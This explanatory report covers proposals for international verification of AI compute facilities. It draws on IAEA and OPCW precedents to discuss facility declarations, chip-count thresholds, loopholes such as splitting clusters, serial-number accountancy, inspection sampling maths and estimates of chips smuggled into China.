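# International verification and safeguards for AI compute facilities, and their effect on compliance

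## What is being verified, and why AI chips are the proposed object

An international verification regime is a system that the parties to an agreement use to check on one another. Typically the parties report what they hold, inspectors compare the report with what they find on site, and a political body decides what to do about any mismatch. Governments have run such regimes for nuclear material since the early 1960s, for missiles since the late 1980s and for chemical plants since 1997. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed one for the large groups of chips that companies use to train AI models.

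Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot verify that rivals are doing the same, because a state that held back alone could fall behind. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise argues that good verification can make a state more confident that giving up a weapon will improve its security.

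As of December 2026, no international system for inspecting AI compute (computing power) is in force. The agreements that would create one are still proposals, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. The US-China dialogue on AI has not led to any inspections.

### Verification, safeguards, norms and compliance

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board that does not represent the UN's views, defines it more loosely as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. That definition also covers claims that no agreement requires, such as a developer's statement that it ran a safety test.

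Safeguards are narrower. They are the standing system of declarations, accounting, inspection and monitoring for civilian facilities that could serve a forbidden use. A power reactor is legal and a bomb made from its plutonium may not be, so inspectors keep returning to the reactor. Most proposals for AI clusters have this shape, because the chips that answer customers' questions can also train a model that an agreement forbids. (AI companies use the same word for filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests, which is a different thing.)

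A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is law. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, yet the five oldest nuclear powers had all stopped test explosions by the end of 1996.

A party complies when it does what it promised. Inspectors supply evidence about whether it has, but governments usually make the judgment themselves. In a remark that appears in *Verification, compliance and enforcement* (2015), Patricia Lewis of Chatham House explained that this evidence matters because without it, a few national intelligence agencies would be the only judges of who had broken a disarmament treaty.

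### Three kinds of inspectorate

An inspectorate is the body that carries out verification. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards. Each state makes a declaration, a formal statement of its nuclear facilities and material. IAEA inspectors compare it with what they observe, and the Agency draws conclusions every year. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, accept safeguards only by voluntary offer. The IAEA's record therefore provides little evidence of how either country would behave under compulsory inspection.

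Since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts no party. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical plants whose products could be used in weapons. These visits are the closer precedent for AI because private companies own most of the plants and have trade secrets to protect.

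States can also inspect each other directly. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet officials visited each other's missile sites. The SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, had the same first stage as the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Each side also relied on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. New START, the later treaty that capped American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

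In all three cases inspectors had something physical to measure. An AI model is a file of numbers, and Help Net Security points out that an outsider cannot tell from those numbers whether the model would, for example, escalate a conflict. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, cannot yet answer such questions reliably for a second party. This is why there is interest in verifying the machines that produce the file.

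### What a training cluster is

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large body of data. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, nearly all of it simple. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication. An AI chip can do many of these operations at once, but one chip would still take centuries to train a frontier model, so developers split the job across tens of thousands of chips.

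Those chips have to exchange partial results constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle, so a cluster needs fast links as well as chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. The parts could in principle sit in different cities, but communication overhead usually keeps them in one place.

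A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues calculate from this figure that a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts (MW), not counting networking, storage or cooling. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would need about 128 MW. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so the site also needs industrial cooling, and the facility can cover several football fields.

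Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. One copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon Web Services that put inference at 80 to 90% of the workload. The same chips can be used for training and inference, and a data centre looks much the same in either case. To remove this ambiguity, more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026 manufacturing chips that run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of them explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

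### How to calculate training compute

The compute that goes into a training run is a product of four terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is the speed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is less than 1 because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other.

Take 100,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each, 40% utilisation and 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Then

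100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A US executive order required reports above 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) lists both thresholds, and neither attaches any duty to inference. The cluster in the example would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the former US threshold in 29.

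A cluster running for a year provides as much compute as one four times its size running for three months, so a limit on cluster size does not by itself limit training compute.

Some of the terms are easier for an outsider to establish than others. Inspectors can count chips, look up their peak speeds and check how much time has passed. Utilisation is harder to establish because it depends on the operator's software and on what the chips are doing. The example gives 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%, so if the legal limit lies between those figures, the utilisation estimate determines whether the total appears to exceed it. Baker and colleagues list estimating the achievable utilisation for a given workload as an open research problem.

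Quantities of AI chips are now also measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. US export regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That works out to about 16,000 TPP per H100, or 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which matches the round figure above.

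Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents may hold fewer than 50,000 physical chips. The ratio also depends on the number format, because recent designs have gained the most speed on low-precision numbers. An agreement would have to specify a format, or the parties could keep disputing the count.

### The case for monitoring compute

The case for verifying compute is that frontier AI requires it, it is physical and countable, and few companies make it. Sastry and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board repeated it with little change a year later.

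Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or a little longer, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. This matters for verification because it concentrated the most capable models in the largest and most conspicuous buildings.

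Physical goods are also easier to withhold than information. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Data, algorithms and trained models, however, are very easy to copy. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Chips are easier to count than the alternatives are to measure, because they are mass-produced and have published specifications, whereas nobody has a good measure of an algorithm's quality or a research team's talent. The total is large but manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would be about half of one percent of that total, which gives some idea of how accurate the accounting would have to be.

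The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They conclude that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory. That seems right for now, but the concentration may not last. Export controls already exploit it, and Sastry and colleagues warn that these controls give the countries they target a reason to build a separate supply chain.

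The argument so far supports looking at compute, but it does not show that the checks would work between rivals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers a simple reporting system technically feasible. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before renting out the chips. The experts the board consulted disagreed widely about verification built into the hardware. The optimists expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful than the pessimists, but they too say that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

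### How the link between compute and capability loosens

The claim that compute is necessary is the weakest part of the argument. A FLOP threshold is useful only if training compute predicts what a model can do, and two developments undermine that assumption.

One is heavier use of compute after training, since a model that spends longer on a problem, or tries it many times, often does better. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the main phase of training. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, those four tenfold increases are worth about 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold, but it competes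 with models trained with a hundred times the threshold.

The gains from extra inference are largest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques also reach a point beyond which more inference adds nothing, though Ord notes that laboratories have been raising that limit quickly. Because inference also runs on chips, an inspectorate that tracks chips would still see this capacity even where a rule about training runs missed it. Growth in inference therefore mainly weakens the training threshold, although tracking is complicated by the fact that inference is far easier than training to spread across many sites. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own to sustain a regime.

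Better algorithms are the more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips anyone needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that compute efficiency rose between fourfold and eightfold a year for two families of Meta's Llama models, depending on the family and the method. The uncertainty is large, with one of the 95% intervals running from 1 (no gain) to 10. Some dangerous systems may not need much compute anyway, and Sastry and colleagues concede that narrow military models would require other tools.

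How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If states mainly fear falling behind a rival, a small cluster that can reproduce a two-year-old model matters little, and the largest sites remain the most important to monitor. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the size of cluster that must be detected shrinks every year. If efficiency improves fourfold annually, the 90-day run in the example would need 25,000 H100s after one year and about 6,250 after two. Those 6,250 chips would draw about 8 MW, which is below the roughly 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the minimum for reliable detection by satellite.

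## How facilities are declared and registered

Inspectors use a declaration to determine which places to check. Governments write their own declarations, which may give inaccurate figures for a listed facility or leave a facility out. IAEA guidance treats the first problem as one of correctness and the second as one of completeness, and the agency's agreements with states entitle it to verify both. Completeness is harder to verify because an inspector inside a declared plant can recount what is there but cannot see an undeclared one.

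### Nuclear declarations

When a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, enters into force, the state has 30 days from the end of that month to send the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. The report leaves out material still in mining or ore processing. The IAEA asks states not to delay the report if they are unsure it is complete, since they can correct it later.

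The state also sends the IAEA design information on each existing facility within 60 days of entry into force, covering the plant's purpose, processing capacity, layout and flow of material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2024) version of the design information questionnaire begins with the name, address, owner, operator, purpose, status and construction dates. The IAEA uses the answers to decide which safeguards measures the plant needs, and inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the answers.

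The IAEA and the state then negotiate a facility attachment, which sets out how safeguards will work at that plant. The attachment is part of the "subsidiary arrangements", which the two sides can change without amending the main agreement. An AI agreement would probably need something similar, because chip designs change much faster than governments can renegotiate treaties.

These documents mostly concern places that hold nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997 to help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work, requires states to declare related industry and research too. Within 180 days the state describes every building on each nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make specialised nuclear equipment, uranium mines and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It updates most of this every year by 15 May.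 The AI equivalents would be chip factories, equipment makers and planned data centres. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025.

States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures. The original version also suspended the initial report. Thirteen states still had that version in mid-2025, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them. The revised version, in force for 86 states, requires the report. By analogy, an AI agreement could exempt a country with a few hundred chips from routine inspection, but it should still require that country to file a declaration.

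### When a new plant must be declared

The original version of Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements normally required a state to send the IAEA design information at least 180 days before a new plant first received nuclear material. A state could therefore build almost an entire enrichment plant without telling the IAEA and still comply.

The IAEA's board changed this in 1992. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first. The IAEA accepts a first notice that gives only the number, type and approximate power of the planned reactors. The state must then complete the questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and complete it again for the plant as built at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

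Early notice gives inspectors time to plan and lets designers leave room for cameras and other equipment. It also makes satellite images of undeclared construction more useful as evidence, because the construction may itself be a violation. Under the old rule, such an image proved nothing, since the deadline for declaring the site might not have passed. *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), from the FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says that Iran broke ground on a reactor near Darkovin without first giving the IAEA the required information. Iran had announced in 2021 that it would stop applying the modified code, but the IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend it on its own.

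For an AI cluster, the delivery of chips is the equivalent of nuclear material arriving. Reactors take years to build, but xAI said in 2024 that it had assembled its first 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days, in an existing factory building in Memphis. On a schedule that short, an operator might not have decided to build 180 days before the chips arrive. A workable AI rule would probably require notice when the operator decides to build or orders the chips, whichever comes first. It would also have to cover expansion, since operators often add chips to a site that is already running. Nuclear rules also have a precedent for this, since a state must report a significant change to a plant as soon as it decides to make the change.

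### Thresholds for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover an industry with far more sites. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, as the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close relatives with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses widely. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because these plants might be able to switch production. The counts below come from the OPCW (2025).

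| Category | Annual amount that triggers a declaration | Annual amount that allows inspection | Declarable facilities, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Separate rules, with a ceiling of 1 tonne per state | All declared facilities | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold | 457 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 10 |
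| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in either case | 4,617 | 137 |

The Schedule 2 thresholds exclude laboratory quantities. The lowest, 1 kg, applies to BZ, an incapacitating agent that can itself be used as a weapon. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) applies the thresholds to sites that produce, process or consume the chemicals, while its *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) counts only production. One reason for the narrower Schedule 3 rule is that covering users would require declarations from shampoo factories, because triethanolamine, a precursor of nitrogen mustard, is also a shampoo ingredient.

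The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons from the fourth category. This excludes many oil refineries, whose main products lack the phosphorus that nerve agents need. These exclusions keep the workload manageable but reduce coverage, and some of what they leave out is dangerous. For example, a site could make 29 tonnes a year of phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War, without reaching the Schedule 3 threshold.

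A company files with its national authority, and the state passes the declaration to the OPCW. In Britain a company commits an offence if it knowingly gives false information. States report past activity every year and, for scheduled chemicals, planned activity. For the fourth category they give production only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so competitors learn less than they would from exact figures.

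Even routine declarations are often late or contain mistakes. Of the 88 states with something to declare for 2023, 68 filed on time, according to a status report by the OPCW (2025). Inspectors made 200 industry visits in 2024 and recommended adding information to the declaration in 108 cases. Three visits were to plants that did not qualify for inspection but had been declared incorrectly. The OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance in any of the 200 visits. An AI inspectorate should therefore expect frequent clerical errors and would need a way to correct them without treating each one as a suspected violation.

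### What an AI declaration could contain

An AI facility form could borrow most of its structure from these precedents. It would give the site's address and a map, its owner and operator, and its status and construction dates. It would also list the number of chips of each type, the speed of the cluster's internal network and of its links to other sites, the power supply, and the main users.

Inspectors could check some of these entries against others. As calculated earlier, 100,000 H100s in standard servers need about 128 MW before cooling, so 50,000 would need about 64 MW. If a site declared 50,000 H100s but had a 200 MW supply, the inspectorate would have reason to ask about the difference, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as room for expansion.

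The operator should fill in the form, because the owner of the building may not know what its tenants have installed. One company can own the building, another can own the chips, and a third can rent the computing time. The British chemical form handles a similar arrangement by asking separately for the owner and operator of the site and of each plant. A national authority would check the forms and send them to the inspectorate. The state would be responsible for the declaration under the agreement, and the company would be responsible for its own entries under domestic law.

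The names of principal users are the most commercially sensitive part of a declaration, because a customer list shows who is preparing a large training run. The form could require names only for users above a set share of the site's capacity, and use ranges for those below it.

### How to choose a threshold

A threshold should start from the training run that the agreement forbids. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the smallest cluster that could complete it in a given time:

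number of chips = forbidden compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose an agreement limits runs to 10^26 FLOP, and negotiators think a violator might continue a run for a year. With H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, about 7,900 chips would be enough to reach the limit. A run that had to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000. The declaration threshold should therefore be below 7,900 chips, say 7,500. The agreement would also need a way to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

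A very low threshold catches more facilities but brings in universities and small firms. A draft treaty from 2025, discussed later, would set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. One compromise, suggested by the chemical rules, is to require declarations above a low threshold and allow routine inspections only above a higher one. A small operator would fill in a form each year but rarely be inspected.

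### How an operator could split a cluster

An operator that wanted 32,000 H100s without declaring them could build five clusters of 6,400, each below the 7,500-chip threshold. At 40% utilisation, no single cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year. If fast links let all five work together at the same utilisation, they would reach about 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

How an agreement could stop this depends on what the five clusters have in common. If they are on one site under one operator, the agreement can count them together. In a UK government example for chemicals, three plants on one site expect to make 50, 30 and 45 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold. Their total is 125 kg, so the company must declare all three.

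The operator might respond by giving each building to a different subsidiary. The British definition of a site requires "one operational control", which leaves room for argument about whether the subsidiaries are separate. The Additional Protocol's definition is stricter, and the IAEA tells states to ignore ownership when deciding which buildings belong to a site and to include buildings that provide essential services to the nuclear facility.

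If the five clusters are in different towns, a site rule no longer works, but a common-ownership rule does. The operator would have to add up all the clusters its parent company controls, and the total of 32,000 chips is well above 7,500. Nuclear reporting has a comparable rule for uranium at an early stage of processing. A state declares each location with more than 10 tonnes, and also reports the combined total for locations with between 1 and 10 tonnes if that total exceeds 10 tonnes. Five stores of 6 tonnes each would therefore appear in the declaration. If the AI rule likewise counted every cluster above 750 chips, the operator would have to split its chips across at least 43 sites to avoid declaring them.

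Unrelated companies might also own the five clusters and rent them to the same customer. The agreement would then need a rule that counts clusters as one if fast connections join them or if one customer uses them for the same run. The Additional Protocol already lets the IAEA ask about a location outside a declared site if it thinks the two are "functionally related".

Rules like these prohibit the use of a loophole, but they do not reveal clusters that an operator is willing to lie about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government trying to cheat would spread its training across many sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips at each. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Exempting small facilities would therefore work much less well when the potential violator is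 a state than when it is a company looking for a way around the rules.

Cloud companies would have to help apply the rule on linked sites, since they know who rents their chips. An identity check would record the customer's legal name and ultimate owner, and ideally how much capacity it rents. A customer that rented 6,400 chips from each of five providers would look unremarkable to each, so a national authority would have to combine their records. Customers could still hide their total by renting through shell companies, unless providers checked who controlled those companies.

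### What governments register today

The AI rules now in force mostly register models or developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The second trigger resembles modified Code 3.1, because a company planning a large run usually knows its size in advance. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The notification covers the model and does not create a register of the sites where it was trained.

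New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of frontier models to register with the state. This requirement also applies to the company, regardless of where its chips are located.

In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 briefly required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in a single data centre and had fast links. This threshold is the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A cluster half that size could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, although the order separately required reports on training runs of that size. Companies could also have avoided the cluster threshold by splitting their machines between sites, because two linked data centres with 60,000 H100s each would both have been below it.

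In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies meet these duties through quarterly reports, which would also have covered clusters they planned to acquire within six months. Earlier that year it had proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. It had not finalised either proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which ended the order's reporting duty for clusters.

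The closest thing to a facility register now in force is the European database created under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. Data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must report their operator, location and energy use to it every year. A cluster of about 400 H100s would meet this threshold, but its operator would not have to report what the machines compute.

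## How AI chips could be counted and tracked

A declaration gives the number of chips at a site on one date. Inspectors then have to check whether the number was right and whether the chips stay there. Nuclear inspectors have the same task with uranium and plutonium, and they use a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy.

### Nuclear material accountancy

At regular intervals the operator of a nuclear plant measures everything it holds. The inspectorate compares the result with the plant's records and calculates the material unaccounted for:

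material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If measurements were perfect, any balance other than zero would mean that material had gone missing or that a record was false. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the balance is almost never zero, because scales and chemical analyses have small errors and some material sticks to the pipes. The errors grow with the amount processed. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel with a measurement error of 1%, the balance could be off by 80 kg even if nobody has taken anything.

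Inspectors therefore need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a weapon cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). The 80 kg error above is ten significant quantities of plutonium, so an annual balance alone would be of little use at such a plant.

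The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for how quickly it aims to detect a diversion. The goal is one month for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium and one year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further to make a bomb. These goals determine how often inspectors visit.

Iran is a recent example of nuclear accounting being interrupted. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Five months later inspectors had still not seen it, and the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where declared items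 are. The IAEA needs a new report from Iran and has to verify the stock again, because it cannot just resume the old record.

### What changes when the items are chips

Each AI chip is a separate object with a serial number, so inspectors can count chips rather than weigh them, just as they already count a reactor's fuel assemblies. The count should match the site's records exactly. Suppose a site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships 5,000 and scraps 1,500. It should end the year with 105,500. If inspectors count 104,500, then 1,000 chips are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the gap.

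The operator can still falsify what goes into the balance. It could report 1,000 working chips as scrapped, so an agreement should require operators to keep failed chips until an inspector can watch them being destroyed. It could also fill empty slots with older chips, or with dummy boards that carry copied serial numbers. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart, in a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want inspectors to check each chip's identity as well as the total. Printed labels are easy to copy, so a private key stored inside the chip is stronger identification. The key is a secret number that lets the chip sign a message in a way no other chip can imitate, and the H100 already has one. Finally, the operator could move chips between sites so that inspectors count them twice. Simultaneous counts, seals or cameras would make this harder.

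Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. When Nvidia took an inventory of Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. This left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Some might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

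### A significant quantity of chips

For chips, a significant quantity would be the number that could complete a forbidden training run in the time available. For a 90-day run, that is the 32,000 H100-equivalents calculated earlier if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, or about 3,200 if the limit is 10^25 FLOP.

Unlike the 8 kg of plutonium, these figures depend on how long the violator can run the chips. A violator with a year would need only about a quarter as many chips, while one with four times the original number would finish in just over three weeks. The parties would therefore have to agree on a time period before setting the number of chips.

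The timeliness goal follows from the same calculation. If inspectors discover a diversion of 32,000 chips after 30 days, the violator has completed at most a third of the training run. After 90 days it may have a finished model, which it can copy and hide far more easily than the chips. So a one-month goal, as for highly enriched uranium, seems reasonable. It may be stricter than necessary, since the violator also needs time to install the chips in a building with enough power and cooling.

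Scher and Thiergart suggest a stricter standard, under which verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. They assume the violator is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules. By their standard, a state that needs 32,000 chips for a 90-day run should be able to hide no more than about 320. They add that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

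### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors do not need to check every chip. Suppose a register lists N chips, of which d are missing or false, and inspectors pick n entries at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. The chance that any one missing chip escapes the sample is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d escape is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. If b is the chance of missing them all that the inspectorate will accept, then

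n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For 100,000 chips with 1,000 missing and b = 0.05,

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300

Checking 300 entries gives a 95% chance of detecting at least one of the missing chips. Inspectors have to pick the entries from the register, because a sample taken from the racks would include only chips that are present.

The number of checks rises steeply when few chips are missing:

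| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 460 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 36,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 99,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends much more on the fraction missing than on the size of the site. Finding a 1% shortfall takes about 300 checks, even among a million chips.

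A state might try to exploit this by taking only 100 chips from each of 320 sites, for a total of 32,000. Inspectors can counter that by sampling the whole country's register as one list. If the list has ten million chips and 32,000 are missing, about 940 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Scher and Thiergart's stricter standard, under which a state could hide only about 320 chips, would require about 93,000 checks. So many checks are probably practical only if inspectors can do most of them remotely.

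The formula assumes that inspectors can reach the selected chip before the operator can replace it, and that they would recognise a substitute. It also assumes that chips go missing independently, but a thief would probably take whole servers of eight chips. If 125 of a site's 12,500 servers are gone, inspectors need to check about 300 servers, and checking all eight chips in each rather than one barely improves their chances of detecting the theft.

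A single mismatch would not prove a violation. If clerical mistakes affect 100 of 100,000 entries, a sample of 300 has about a one in four chance of including at least one. The inspectorate would therefore need a rule for when to take a larger sample.

### A registry from factory to disposal

Sampling chips from the register can only detect listed chips that are missing, not chips that were never listed, so the quality of the whole system depends on how chips enter the register.

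New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. An inspectorate could audit the factories' stocks and register each chip's type and identity as it leaves. Each company that later handled the chip, such as the server maker, the distributor and the data centre, would document the transfer. The owner would report any sale or move, and the entry would close only when an inspector confirmed that the chip no longer existed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of owners and locations in less than a year if they wanted one. They also suggest housing the chips in fewer data centres, so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit. Companies could still own and rent out their chips.

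Both the sender and the receiver should report each transfer, so that a false report by one conflicts with the other's. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as two countries classifying the same goods differently, but serial numbers would let an inspectorate trace the individual machines.

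Recording only a chip's first buyer would not be enough to track it. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a Bloomberg investigation that found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers containing them to a customer in Malaysia, but did not name the customer. Malaysia's trade minister has since said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would form a partial national registry, although it would start with operators' own reports.

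### Chips already sold or smuggled

Existing chips are the hardest for the registry to cover. Millions were in use before anyone proposed to list them, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Governments would have to find them through sales records, owners' reports, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The best recent estimate of missing AI chips covers those smuggled into China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent remotely.

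Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on documented cases. For that estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The adjustment for undiscovered cases is the most uncertain, because the share of smuggling that is discovered could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

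Among those cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro account for about nine-tenths of the documented total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Other estimates are similar, including one of 452,000 by the newsletter ChinaTalk, but they provide little independent confirmation. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the same work. CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, counted diverted chips using six months of government records and believes its count is almost certainly too low.

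Even with this uncertainty, the estimated number of smuggled chips is large for an agreement that limits training to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 20 significant quantities of chips, with an interval of 9 to 50. A violator would still have to gather enough of them in places with fast links. Many smuggled chips reached their buyers in small lots, so the whole stock is not available for one secret training run.

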